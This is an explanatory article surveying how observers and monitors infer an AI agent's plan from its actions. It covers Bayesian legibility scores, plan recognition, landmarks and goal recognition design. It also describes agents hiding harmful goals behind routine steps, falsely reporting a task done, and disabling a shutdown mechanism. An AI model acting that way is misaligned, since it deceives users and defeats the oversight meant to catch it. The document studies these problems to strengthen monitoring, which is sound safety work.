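# Measuring the legibility of multi-step plans in autonomous agent trajectories

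## What it means for an agent's plan to be legible

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, and reacting to the results. An observer, whether a person or another program, can check each action as it happens, but will find it harder to tell what the actions are for, because the same actions can serve different purposes. Plan legibility is how early, correctly and confidently a given observer can infer an agent's plan from what that observer sees.

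Suppose a company asks an agent to get its customer records ready for a new billing system. The agent lists the files in the billing folder, opens the customer file, saves a copy in a temporary folder, compresses the copy and creates a download link for it. A reviewer who looked at these five steps one at a time would approve them all, because the task concerns those records and the steps are routine office operations. But at least three plans would explain them. The agent may be making a backup that the IT department can restore from the link, preparing the file for the firm that runs the new billing system, or preparing to give the records to an unauthorized outsider. If the next step sends the link to someone, it might show which plan the agent is following, but by then the records may already have leaked.

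An agent's trajectory is the sequence of its actions and the results it observed. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a study of predicting unsafe outcomes, writes this as τ = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is an action and each o is the observation that followed. A prefix is the part of the trajectory up to some point, such as the first three steps. The plan is the goal the agent pursues together with the steps towards it. An observer is any person, algorithm or other model that tries to infer the plan, and a monitor is an observer meant to flag a specified property of the agent's behaviour, such as harm. Many agents also produce a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. Some observers can read that text and some see only the actions.

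### Legible to whom

An employee who knows that the billing firm collects compressed files by link may guess the plan at the fourth step, but a monitor that sees the same commands and has no information about the firm cannot. Legibility is therefore a property of the agent and observer together, not of the trajectory alone.

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, describe a truck that has to deliver two of four packages, which are split evenly between factories A and B. Two observers know the stock but not which pair the truck is after, so they start with six possible goals. The friendly observer can tell from barcodes which factory a package came from, but the hostile observer cannot tell the packages apart. When the truck loads both packages from factory A, the friendly observer knows the goal exactly, while the hostile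 one still faces all six. If the truck loaded one package from each factory, even the friendly observer would still face four. The truck can arrange this difference on purpose only because it knows what each observer can sense, but the same actions would reveal more to the friendly observer even if nobody had arranged it.

Observers also differ in what they expect. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), in *Explicability?*, note that an observer may be wrong about the agent's beliefs, goals, abilities or rewards, and has limited computing power. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, therefore calculate legibility using the observer's model of the agent, even if that model is inaccurate. A robot that tries to be legible has to estimate what the observer thinks the robot is doing.

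Legibility also depends on what the observer wants to infer. This could be the goal, the remaining steps, or whether harm will result, and knowing one does not give the others. An observer may know that the billing agent is making a backup but not whether it will delete the original afterwards, or see that it is about to send the link but not know why. A monitor that notices customer data behind a public link can predict a leak without any view about the goal. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs with harmless instructions and no attacker, tests this last kind of inference. Its auditors label a finished trajectory safe or unsafe and mark the risky steps, without having to name a goal.

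### The planning researchers' vocabulary

Researchers in robotics and automated planning studied goals and remaining steps for years before language-model agents existed. By 2019, they were using several terms whose meanings overlapped and sometimes conflicted. Chakraborti and colleagues sorted these terms as follows.

| Term | Effect on the observer | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | The behaviour fits what the observer expects, given a goal | Inexplicable behaviour |
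| Legible, or transparent | The behaviour narrows down the possible goals | Goal obfuscation, or privacy: several goals stay possible |
| Predictable | The behaviour narrows down the possible ways to continue, given a goal | Plan obfuscation: many continuations stay possible |

Legibility in this sense concerns only the goal, not the whole plan. The examples use a robot on a grid that cannot move backwards. With three possible destinations, a route is legible if its opening moves reveal the destination. A robot with a protruding arm may sensibly take a detour to keep the arm off a wall, but the detour is inexplicable to anyone who expects the shortest route. It is still predictable once it has begun, because only one continuation remains. The reverse happens when two routes are equally short. Both are explicable, but the observer cannot predict which one the robot will finish until it has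 committed to one. The reviewer who approves the billing agent's steps one by one is doing something close to testing explicability. All five steps pass because they are what one would expect under the harmless plans, so the reviewer learns very little about which plan the agent has.

Security is a stricter form of privacy. An observer who has a copy of the planning software could run it with each candidate goal and see which one reproduces the behaviour. A secure planner produces the same observable behaviour whichever candidate is the real goal, so this test can't identify it. Chakraborti and colleagues use "deception" both for hiding the real goal among others and for making a decoy look more likely than the real goal.

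These definitions came with different assumptions. Explicability and predictability took the goal as known, and legibility did not. In a 2021 survey Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, brought them into one framework. The observer holds several hypotheses about the agent, watches a prefix, and updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. One extra hypothesis, M₀, stands for "none of the above". It gives every possible behaviour the same small likelihood, as though the agent were acting at random. The three measures then become statements about the observer's beliefs:

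- Explicability grows with 1 − P(M₀ | prefix), the probability that one of the observer's explicit hypotheses is right.
- Legibility grows with P(true goal | prefix), counting only the explicit hypotheses. Any other feature of the agent can take the place of the goal.
- Predictability grows with P(actual remaining steps | prefix), averaged over the hypotheses.

In the survey's example, a manager expects an office robot to deliver either coffee or mail. Under older definitions, a very roundabout path could count as the most legible way to signal "coffee" if it made even less sense for mail. M₀ adds the possibility that the robot is doing neither. The manager begins to suspect this when the robot takes such a path, and the legibility score drops. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible, though they had tested their framework with people only in preliminary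 user studies. The extra hypothesis seems even more important for a general-purpose agent, since nobody can list every plan it might have.

They also point out that an observer cannot tell whether an agent's behaviour is leading it to a true conclusion or a false one. The observer's confidence is therefore not enough for legibility. In their scheme, deceptive behaviour lowers the observer's belief in the truth, while obfuscating behaviour leaves the observer's beliefs spread over many possibilities.

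### Opacity, deception and drift

Suppose the billing agent plans to give the records to an outsider. It names the copy with a string of digits, writes no note, and does nothing to suggest a backup. This is strategic opacity, in which each action looks acceptable and the plan behind them is hard to infer, but nothing points the observer to a false plan. The plan need not be harmful, and the agent need not be trying to hide it. An agent that silently prepared the file for the billing firm would be just as opaque. Safety researchers worry about the harmful version. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) proposes a defence against it, and describes harmful objectives that break down into individually plausible actions and become apparent only over the full trajectory.

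Suppose an agent makes a copy, names it "backup-before-migration", and writes in the log that it is saving a backup, then sends an outsider a link to the copy. This is deception, because the agent acts or speaks to make the observer believe something false.

In unplanned drift, individually acceptable steps add up to harm that no plan aimed at. For example, the billing agent really is making a backup, but the company's storage service makes new links public by default, and strangers find the records. *SafetyDrift* defines drift as a trajectory that violates a safety property as a whole, even though every action looks safe in its immediate context. Because this definition doesn't consider intent, it would also cover the agent that leaked the records on purpose. A detector based on it can therefore catch the leak without showing whether anyone planned it.

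Silence is hard to classify as either opacity or deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* describes a disagreement about whether keeping someone ignorant is deceptive. Under the traditional definition it is not, because deception requires intentionally causing a false belief, but some philosophers count preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as "negative deception". Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* distinguishes deception from withholding information, and that distinction is necessary to separate deception from opacity. But an omission can also cause a false belief, which is why *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that must weigh honesty against confidentiality and completing the task, counts misdirection by framing or omission as deception.

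*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday office and shopping tasks, counts an omission as concealment only if the agent already knew the fact and left it out of a report that implied completeness or should have disclosed it. It never counts an honest report of failure as deception. In one task, a user asked an agent to forward a return-label email, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote a text file under the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher task-completion score. By the same rule, a billing agent that ends with a seemingly full list of its actions but leaves out the link to the outsider has deceived the company. If it files no report and gives no false impression in any other way, it has only been opaque.

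### Why actions rarely establish intent

Zhang and colleagues judge deception by what the agent knew and what it reported, and make no claim about its intent. *Trilemma* does the same. Many philosophers would object that deception has to be intentional, but intent is very hard to infer from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists what an observer would need to identify a goal from behavioural experiments. The observer must see everything and be able to design environments and test the agent in them, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

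Confusion and bad intent can produce the same action. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, imagine a coding agent that puts a bug into the code that monitors it. This could be sabotage or a mistake, and a confused model needs a different remedy from a scheming one. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search for real incidents in public sources, faces the same ambiguity when agents delete files nobody asked them to delete, and it instructs its classifier to assume ordinary error when in doubt. *Model Incrimination*, which offers six test environments for such investigations, starts from the premise that concerning behaviour alone does not establish misalignment.

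*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled their shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, even when instructed not to, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether the problems or the shutdown instruction took priority. When the instructions made the priority clear, the behaviour disappeared. They tested this by changing the instructions and running the models again, which someone with only the log of a finished run cannot do.

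The log is sometimes enough to distinguish a deceptive agent from a merely opaque one. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the agent has asserted. A billing agent that logs a backup and then emails the link to an outsider leaves this kind of evidence. A merely opaque agent does not, because it has asserted nothing that its actions could contradict.

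### Faithful and monitorable reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that on sufficiently hard tasks a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so some of its real reasoning must appear there. It also warns that the chain of thought is incomplete and may leave out the incriminating part. Readable text can still have these omissions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses "legibility" for whether a person can follow the reasoning text. A text can score well on this even if it reveals nothing about the final output.

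A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produces the model's output. It is monitorable by a given monitor if that monitor can use it to accurately predict a specified property of the model's behaviour.

A chain of thought can become less faithful while remaining mostly monitorable. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in fewer words. Since nobody can observe faithfulness directly, they measured how much the chain of thought helped another model predict the trained model's answers to related questions. That help fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but monitors could mostly still tell when a biasing cue had changed an answer. Much of the fall came from the trained models answering less consistently, which no explanation could have made up for,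 so the fall is weaker evidence about the reasoning text than it first appears.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, report a case in which a monitor failed even though there was some evidence that the stated reasoning affected the model's verdict. When they suppressed an internal signal associated with one reasoning step in a model looking for security flaws in code, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random signals. Yet the monitor, a jury of three language models that could see the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, gave the analyses exactly the right grade only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always giving the most common grade. In a second experiment, on answers that a hint from an authority might have swayed, a monitor correctly separated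 the changed answers from the unchanged ones. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success may not have depended on the reasoning text.

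## A robot arm that shows early which object it will take

Suppose a person and a robot are clearing a table together. Two objects are left, close to each other, and the robot starts reaching for one. The person wants to pick up the other, so the sooner they can tell where the robot's hand is going, the better. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gives a mathematical account of what makes this easy or hard. It argues that motion that reveals the robot's intentions is different from motion people expect, and that the two often conflict. Roboticists had often assumed that moving in the expected way would be enough to make a robot's intentions clear.

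Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects to see. This is closer to what Chakraborti and colleagues later called "explicable" behaviour than to what they called "predictable". Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare legible and predictable motion to handwriting. People write carefully when someone else has to read it, but in a diary they use their usual handwriting, which is what a friend who opened the diary would expect to see.

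If there is only one object on the table, a straight reach is both predictable and legible. With two neighbouring objects, people still expect a straight reach, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either one. A hand that swings out on the side of its target away from the other object shows early where it is going, but it surprises anyone who expected a straight line.

### From costs to a score

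To score a path, a robot needs a model of how the observer reasons. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect others to act efficiently. They give each path ξ a cost C[ξ], which is lower for more efficient paths. In most of their examples, the lowest-cost path is a straight line at constant speed. S is the starting point, Q is the robot's current position, and V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of any path from Q to a goal G. The derivation has four steps.

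1. The observer expects cheap paths without ruling out expensive ones, so P(ξ) is proportional to exp(−C[ξ]). Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.
2. The probability of seeing a certain prefix, given goal G, is the total probability of all paths to G that begin with that prefix, divided by the total probability of all paths from S to G.
3. There are infinitely many such paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each total using its cheapest path. This gives P(prefix | G) ≈ exp(−C[prefix] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)), up to a constant.
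4. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior probability of G and divides by the sum over all the candidate goals. The cost of the prefix is the same for every goal, so it cancels.

The result is

P(G | prefix) = exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) · P(G) / Σ exp(V_G′(S) − V_G′(Q)) · P(G′),

where the sum runs over every candidate goal G′. Suppose two goals each cost 10 from the start, and after some prefix the cheapest way on costs 6 for the first goal and 8 for the second. The robot has come 4 units nearer to the first goal and 2 units nearer to the second. With equal priors, the first goal has probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or about 0.88.

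The legibility score is the average of the true goal's probability over the whole path, with more weight on early moments:

Legibility[ξ] = ∫ P(true goal | prefix up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with for example f(t) = T − t,

where T is the duration of the path. To see the effect of the weights, take four moments with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and two paths that both start at a probability of 0.5. If the probability rises to 0.88 at the second moment and stays there, the path scores 0.73. If it rises only at the fourth, the path scores 0.54.

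The same average works for an AI agent's log, which is a list of separate actions rather than a continuous curve. Persiani and Hellström replace the integral with a weighted sum over the plan's prefixes (the first action, the first two actions, and so on). Observers may also miss parts of the path, so Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, calculate the 2013 score separately for each observer from the part of the path that observer can see.

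### How people reacted to exaggerated paths

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. The reach was either direct or followed a path with a higher legibility score. Viewers stopped the video once they knew the goal. A wrong answer earned 0 points, and a right answer earned more the earlier it came. Viewers averaged 6.75 points with the more legible paths and 5.73 with the direct ones. The effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in viewers' points.

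The prediction about what people expect failed for HERB, whose direct reach did not match viewers' expectations any better than its legible reach did. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, each imagined a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. Every probability in the formula depends on C, and C differed between these observers.

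The formula also has a weakness, because the cost of the prefix cancels out. In the worked case, the first goal's probability is 0.88 whether the prefix cost 4 or 400. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa used an algorithm that starts from the predictable path and gradually adjusts it to raise the score. The path began to bulge away from the other object, much as animators exaggerate a movement, although nobody had programmed the algorithm to exaggerate. They also proved that with two goals this may never stop, because a wider swing always scores higher. They therefore limited the total cost of the path and called the paths within that limit a "trust region", where they expected their model of the observer to hold.

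To find out where the limit should be, they made seven paths for the dot. One was the predictable path, and the others had limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people, showed each person one path in a slow, 28-second video, and got 297 usable responses. All the paths with limits of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the predictable one. Mean legibility was highest at 40. It did not fall significantly at higher limits, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

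The answers at 320 suggested a reason. People either guessed near the start or waited until the end, so a measure that recorded only when they stopped the video missed any confusion in the middle. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of the predictable path or of a path with a limit of 40 or 320, then named the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence, with wrong guesses counted against it, was lower at 320 than at 40. People who saw the 320 path also believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither object.

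The algorithm had therefore raised the score by choosing paths that made real observers doubt both goals. The formula could not represent this doubt because it divides all the probability among the listed goals. In Sreedharan and colleagues' terms, it gives M₀, the "none of the above" hypothesis, a prior of zero. They add that people who know an agent is trying to signal something may tolerate stranger behaviour, so the best limit could depend on what the observers have been told.

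The limit of 40 is meaningful only in this scene with one dot and two goals, but the same problem could arise if developers trained an AI agent to maximise a legibility score. The score could keep rising after human reviewers had stopped understanding the agent better, and a test that let reviewers choose when to answer might not reveal this. Asking them at fixed points would be safer. People also still decide partly by hand how far to exaggerate. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), Legibility Diffuser, a recent system that generates legible motion with a learned model, relies on hand-tuned weights.

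### Inferring the remaining steps

Sometimes the observer knows the goal and needs to know what the robot will do next. In a kitchen, a person may know that the robot is going to cut the vegetables but not in which order. Fisac, Liu and colleagues, in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan t-predictable if an observer who knows the goal can infer the remaining actions after seeing the first t. The score for a plan a₁, …, a_T is

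P_t = P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, a_t).

They calculate the score much as Dragan and Srinivasa calculate the probability of a goal, but with ways to finish the task in place of goals. Suppose that after the first action there are three ways to finish, with costs of 5, 6 and 6. If the robot will take the one with the lowest cost, the score is about 0.58. If the other two had costs of 9 each, the score would be about 0.96. A legible robot must convey a fixed goal, but a t-predictable robot can change both the beginning and the end of its plan so that the beginning reveals the end.

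In their example, a robot has to visit five numbered targets. The shortest route starts at target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, people can easily guess that 2, 3, 4 and 5 will follow.

In an online experiment with 200 usable participants, each person saw a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the rest. The score's predictions correlated strongly with how often people were right (r = 0.87). People generally predicted best when the robot had planned for the number of targets they saw, although after two targets they did not do significantly better with the robot that planned for two (2-predictable) than with the one that planned for one (1-predictable). The 2-predictable robot also annoyed people, one of whom wrote that it "mostly starts out in the worst way". In a second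 study, 14 people steered a small robot to help a larger one, and had to reach some of the larger robot's targets first. They completed the task more often when the larger robot was 1-predictable than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of them preferred working with the 1-predictable robot.

An agent could score well on t-predictability and still be dangerous, because the measure takes the goal as known. A reviewer who wrongly believes the billing agent is making a backup may still predict several of its next steps correctly before the link goes to an outsider.

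### From paths to policies

Many agents act in settings where the same action can have different results, or where the task has no natural end. Researchers have adapted legibility to policies, the rules that determine what an agent does in each state, by scoring one action at a time. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) uses a method in which the agent's reward for taking action a in state x is how probable that action makes its real objective, compared with the other possible objectives. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) compares only two goals, dividing the action's likelihood under the goal the robot has inferred by its likelihood under the most confusable alternative, because scoring whole paths is too slow when a person is steering the robot at the same time.

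Scoring each action separately makes the calculation quick, and an observer doesn't need to remember earlier actions. But it discards the evidence that builds up over several steps. Such a score would reveal almost nothing about the billing agent's plan if each step was about equally likely under every plan and only the combination was unusual.

Faria and colleagues tested their method on teams of two software agents. The leader knew in which order the team had to collect six food items on a grid, and the follower had to infer the next item from the leader's moves. Both agents had to be present to pick up an item. On grids of up to 8×8 squares, a legible leader saved the follower at most about one step per item, but on larger grids it saved 8 to 17 steps. The teams also finished significantly sooner on five of the seven grid sizes.

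Results were less consistent when the pair had to catch seven fleeing prey. On a 10×10 grid, the team with a legible leader needed about 90 steps instead of 113, but on the two larger grids both teams took about as long. Faria and colleagues suggest the prey had more room to cluster while the leader was signalling. The follower in these experiments was an algorithm that inferred goals by Bayes' rule, so the gains may not carry over to human teammates.

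Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, extend legibility to arbitrary policies, including those that have no goal to reach. The agent carries a second model with the same structure as its own, which stands for what the observer believes about it. Normally the agent would choose the action with the highest value Q, its expected long-run reward. To make it legible, they add a term:

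Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · log P(true policy | a, s),

where P is the observer's probability and α sets how much legibility counts. They trained agents to walk through tunnels with coloured floor cells, each with a policy that favoured one colour. As α rose, the agents increasingly avoided the other colours.

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
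| Tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle | 99% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 87% |

Most of the gain in legibility had come by α = 1, and higher values mainly reduced performance. Persiani and Hellström took these results from their earlier *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022), which warns that with too large an α the legibility term overrides the original policy. No human watched the agents in this test. The legibility figures come from the same kind of observer model that the agents had optimised against, so the figures can't show whether people would have become confused, as they did with the dot.

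### Goals that nobody has listed

All these scores depend on which alternatives the true goal is compared with. Suppose the worked case had a third goal, also with a cost of 10 from the start, and with a cost of 7 from the robot's current position. The robot's path is the same, but the probability of the first goal drops from 0.88 to 0.67. An evaluator who hadn't thought of the third goal would overestimate how legible the path was to someone who had.

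The list doesn't have to be complete. A goal that the prefix has made inefficient to reach adds very little to the sum, so leaving it out does little harm. Fisac and colleagues used this to save computing time by counting only the two most efficient ways to finish the task. In 242 of 270 layouts, they still found the same 1-predictable plan as when they counted them all. Leaving out a close rival does much more harm, because the billing agent's backup and its leak, for example, can share their first five steps, and a list with only one of them would make the agent's plan look obvious.

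In a controlled test, evaluators can deal with this by giving agents tasks that share their early steps and asking observers which task each agent is doing. Someone monitoring a general-purpose agent at work has no list of possible tasks to choose from. Adding M₀ would keep the monitor from becoming too confident in the known plans, but it would not identify the real plan.

Another approach is to generate candidate goals as the task unfolds. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), a study of how people infer goals, uses a game in which 9 to 11 lettered blocks can spell 150 to 800 English words. It suggests that a completed part of the task, such as two blocks stacked to read "ng", brings a few of these words to mind, and that people check only those against the player's moves.

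*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do something similar. As a robot helps a person cook, the model proposes dishes, scores how well each fits the person's actions and stated preferences, and drops those that no longer fit. In 967 simulated sessions where the robot did not know the possible recipes, a simpler method that relied only on the person's actions named the right dish at 49.8% of time steps. Its first correct guess came 23% of the way through on average, but its last wrong guess came at 77%. A legibility test that stopped at the first correct guess would therefore have made the cooks' goals look much easier to infer than they were.

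The full method, which used preferences as well as actions, was right at 57.5% of time steps. When the robot could also ask questions, about two per session, accuracy rose to 75–79%, depending on the language model. These inferences were easier than they would be with many real agents, because the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds about the dish.

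## Inferring a goal from part of an action sequence

To use the robot arm's formula, an observer must know the lowest cost of reaching each goal from the robot's current position. This is simple geometry for an arm moving in a straight line. It is much harder for an agent that runs commands, because the observer must work out which command sequences would achieve each goal. Researchers in plan recognition, the study of inferring goals and plans from observed actions, usually avoided this problem by writing the sequences down in advance.

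They call such a collection a plan library. A library for the billing company might contain two ways to back up a file and three ways to send it to a supplier, and the observer would look for entries that match the log. But an observer with only a library cannot recognise a plan that isn't in it. The observer would also have trouble with an agent that backs up and leaks the file in the same run, because there is no general way to merge two stored plans into one.

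### From a library to a planner

Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) replaced the plan library with a planner, a program that takes a description of the starting situation, the available actions and a goal, and finds a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. The observer still has to list the possible goals, but not the plans for reaching them. A goal stays on the list if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the observed order. Other actions may come in between, so the log can have gaps.

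In one example, an agent takes apart a tower of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word needs at least 14 moves. The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick up T from the table. Only a plan for "tray" can include all three moves without going over 14, so "tray" must be the goal.

This test is very strict, because a single wasted step can rule out every goal, including the real one. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned it into a probability. For each goal G, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between their costs is

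Δ(G) = cost(G, with O) − cost(G, without O).

As with the robot arm's paths, plans become exponentially less likely as their cost rises. This gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(G))),

where β is a positive number that sets how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. Bayes' rule then combines P(O | G) with the observer's starting probabilities to give the probability of each goal, as it does for the robot arm.

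Comparing the first plan with the optimal plan overall would lose information. Suppose an agent on a grid first moves up. Three possible goals lie above it, but only the middle one is directly overhead. The move doesn't lengthen the route to any of them, so this comparison wouldn't distinguish them. But the agent could have reached either side goal in as few steps by starting sideways, whereas starting any other way towards the middle goal would have required a detour. The middle goal therefore explains the move best.

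### Backup or leak

Suppose the billing agent is allowed to work only on a copy of the customer file, and each action has a cost of 1. To make a backup, the agent has to copy the file and move the copy to the backup drive. To leak the file, the agent can copy it, create a download link and send the link to an outsider. It can also copy the file, split the copy into two parts and email each part. The observer initially considers a backup and a leak equally likely, and β is 1.

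| Observed so far | Backup: cost with O, without O | Leak: cost with O, without O | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 2, impossible | 3, impossible | 0.50 |
| Copy, create link | 3, 2 | 3, 4 | 0.73 |
| Copy, create link, send link | 4, 2 | 3, 4 | 0.86 |

Copying the file does not help distinguish the two goals, because both require it. Creating the link adds an unnecessary step to a backup, so Δ is 1 and P(O | backup) is 0.27. It saves a step in a leak, so Δ is −1 and P(O | leak) is 0.73.

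The probability of a leak is only 0.86 after the agent has sent the link. With β = 3, it would be 0.95 after the second action and above 0.99 after the third. With the original β, but a starting belief that one agent in 100 leaks files, the last figure in the table would be 0.06. The observer has to choose both β and the starting probabilities, and the log of a single run provides little evidence about either.

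Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on a simulated hacker who tried to break into servers, vandalise them, steal information or do several of these. There were 15 candidate goals. Given 10% of the hacker's actions, the method always ranked the real goal as most likely, though an average of 1.8 goals shared that rank. Given half the actions, it always ranked the real goal first, with no ties. But the hacker always followed an optimal plan, and each result covers only 15 problems.

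The formula also uses only one plan that contains O and one that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and one of them contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4. *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* describes a method that generates many good plans instead. This method improved goal recognition in most test domains when the observations were unreliable.

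### Landmarks

The planner has to solve two problems for every candidate goal. In the block puzzle, with 20 possible words, this took 20 to 35 minutes with a planner that guaranteed optimal plans. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but it missed the right word in 27% of cases even when it was given every action.

Goals can also be inferred from landmarks, which takes less computation. A landmark is a fact that must become true, or an action that the agent must take, in every plan for a goal. To put block A on block B, for example, an agent must at some point be holding A while nothing is on top of B. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) extracts the landmarks for each goal once, then scores the goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has reached. A second version gives more weight to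 landmarks that fewer candidate goals share. An earlier form of the method was more accurate than the planner-based approach on all the available datasets and about ten times faster, according to tests in *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2016).

Landmarks are fast to check because they leave out everything optional. In the billing case, each goal has two landmark facts. Both goals require that a copy exists. A backup also requires the copy to be on the backup drive, while a leak requires an outsider to have the data. The link is not a landmark, because the agent could have emailed the file instead. After the agent copies the file and creates the link, both goals therefore score one half, although the cost comparison already favours a leak. The scores separate only once the outsider has the data. Adding a landmark such as "a link exists or the copy is in parts" would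 separate them earlier.

### Environments that make goals show

While the methods so far start from what an agent has done, *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) defines a measure of how long any agent could act in a given environment without revealing its goal. This measure, worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), is the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin an optimal plan for two different goals. After one more action, at most one goal is still consistent with an optimal plan.

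A planner can calculate the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) of two goals by controlling two imaginary agents, one for each goal. It discounts each step the agents take together, but not enough to make a detour worthwhile. The agents therefore stay together for as long as their optimal plans allow, and the number of steps before they split is the wcd. With more than two goals, the planner repeats this for every pair and takes the highest number.

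In one example, airport passengers walk from a single entrance to either the domestic or the international gates. They can walk four steps before they have to turn left or right, so the wcd is 4. A single well-placed barrier reduces it to 0 without making either route longer. Across four test domains, the search lowered the wcd without requiring longer plans for any goal in only 9% to 47% of problems.

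For software agents, permissions can serve as barriers. In the original billing example, a backup and a leak could share five steps, up to and including the download link. If the company had separate commands for internal and external links, and the IT department accepted only internal ones, the fifth step would be different for each goal. The wcd would fall from 5 to 4, and a reviewer would see the external link before anyone had received it. Keren and colleagues allow only changes that make no goal harder to reach, which is reasonable for airport passengers. A company has no reason to keep leaks easy, so it can go much further. Whether an agent's plan is legible depends partly on the agent's permissions.

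The guarantee holds only if the agent follows an optimal plan and the observer sees every action. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) extends wcd to agents that act inefficiently, whether on purpose or not. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* covers environments where some actions are invisible, and lowers wcd by choosing where to put sensors. The equivalent for a software agent would be choosing which commands to log.

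### Language models as observers

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether language models could infer goals without training or examples for the task. It used four standard planning domains. In Blocks World, an agent stacks lettered blocks, and each problem has about 20 candidate goals. Campus has short plans and only two goals. Driverlog involves moving drivers, trucks and packages, and Dock-Worker Robots has plans of about 52 actions. The last two domains each have about seven candidate goals.

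The models received a formal description of the actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions. They had to give each goal a probability and then explain their answer. An answer counted as accurate if no other goal had a higher probability than the real one. The models were compared with the landmark method, not with Ramírez and Geffner's.

| Accuracy, by share of actions observed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
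|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 59% | 69% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 7% | 21% | 25% |

With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, named an average of 4.9 goals as most likely, while the landmark method named 1.3. Naming more goals makes GPT-OSS look much better than the landmark method, but its precision, which gives less credit for a correct answer that names more goals, was 28%, compared with 39% for the landmark method. GPT-4o was 100% accurate on Campus with 10% of the actions only because it usually named both goals. When every action was visible, GPT-OSS had higher precision than the landmark method, 94% compared with 89%.

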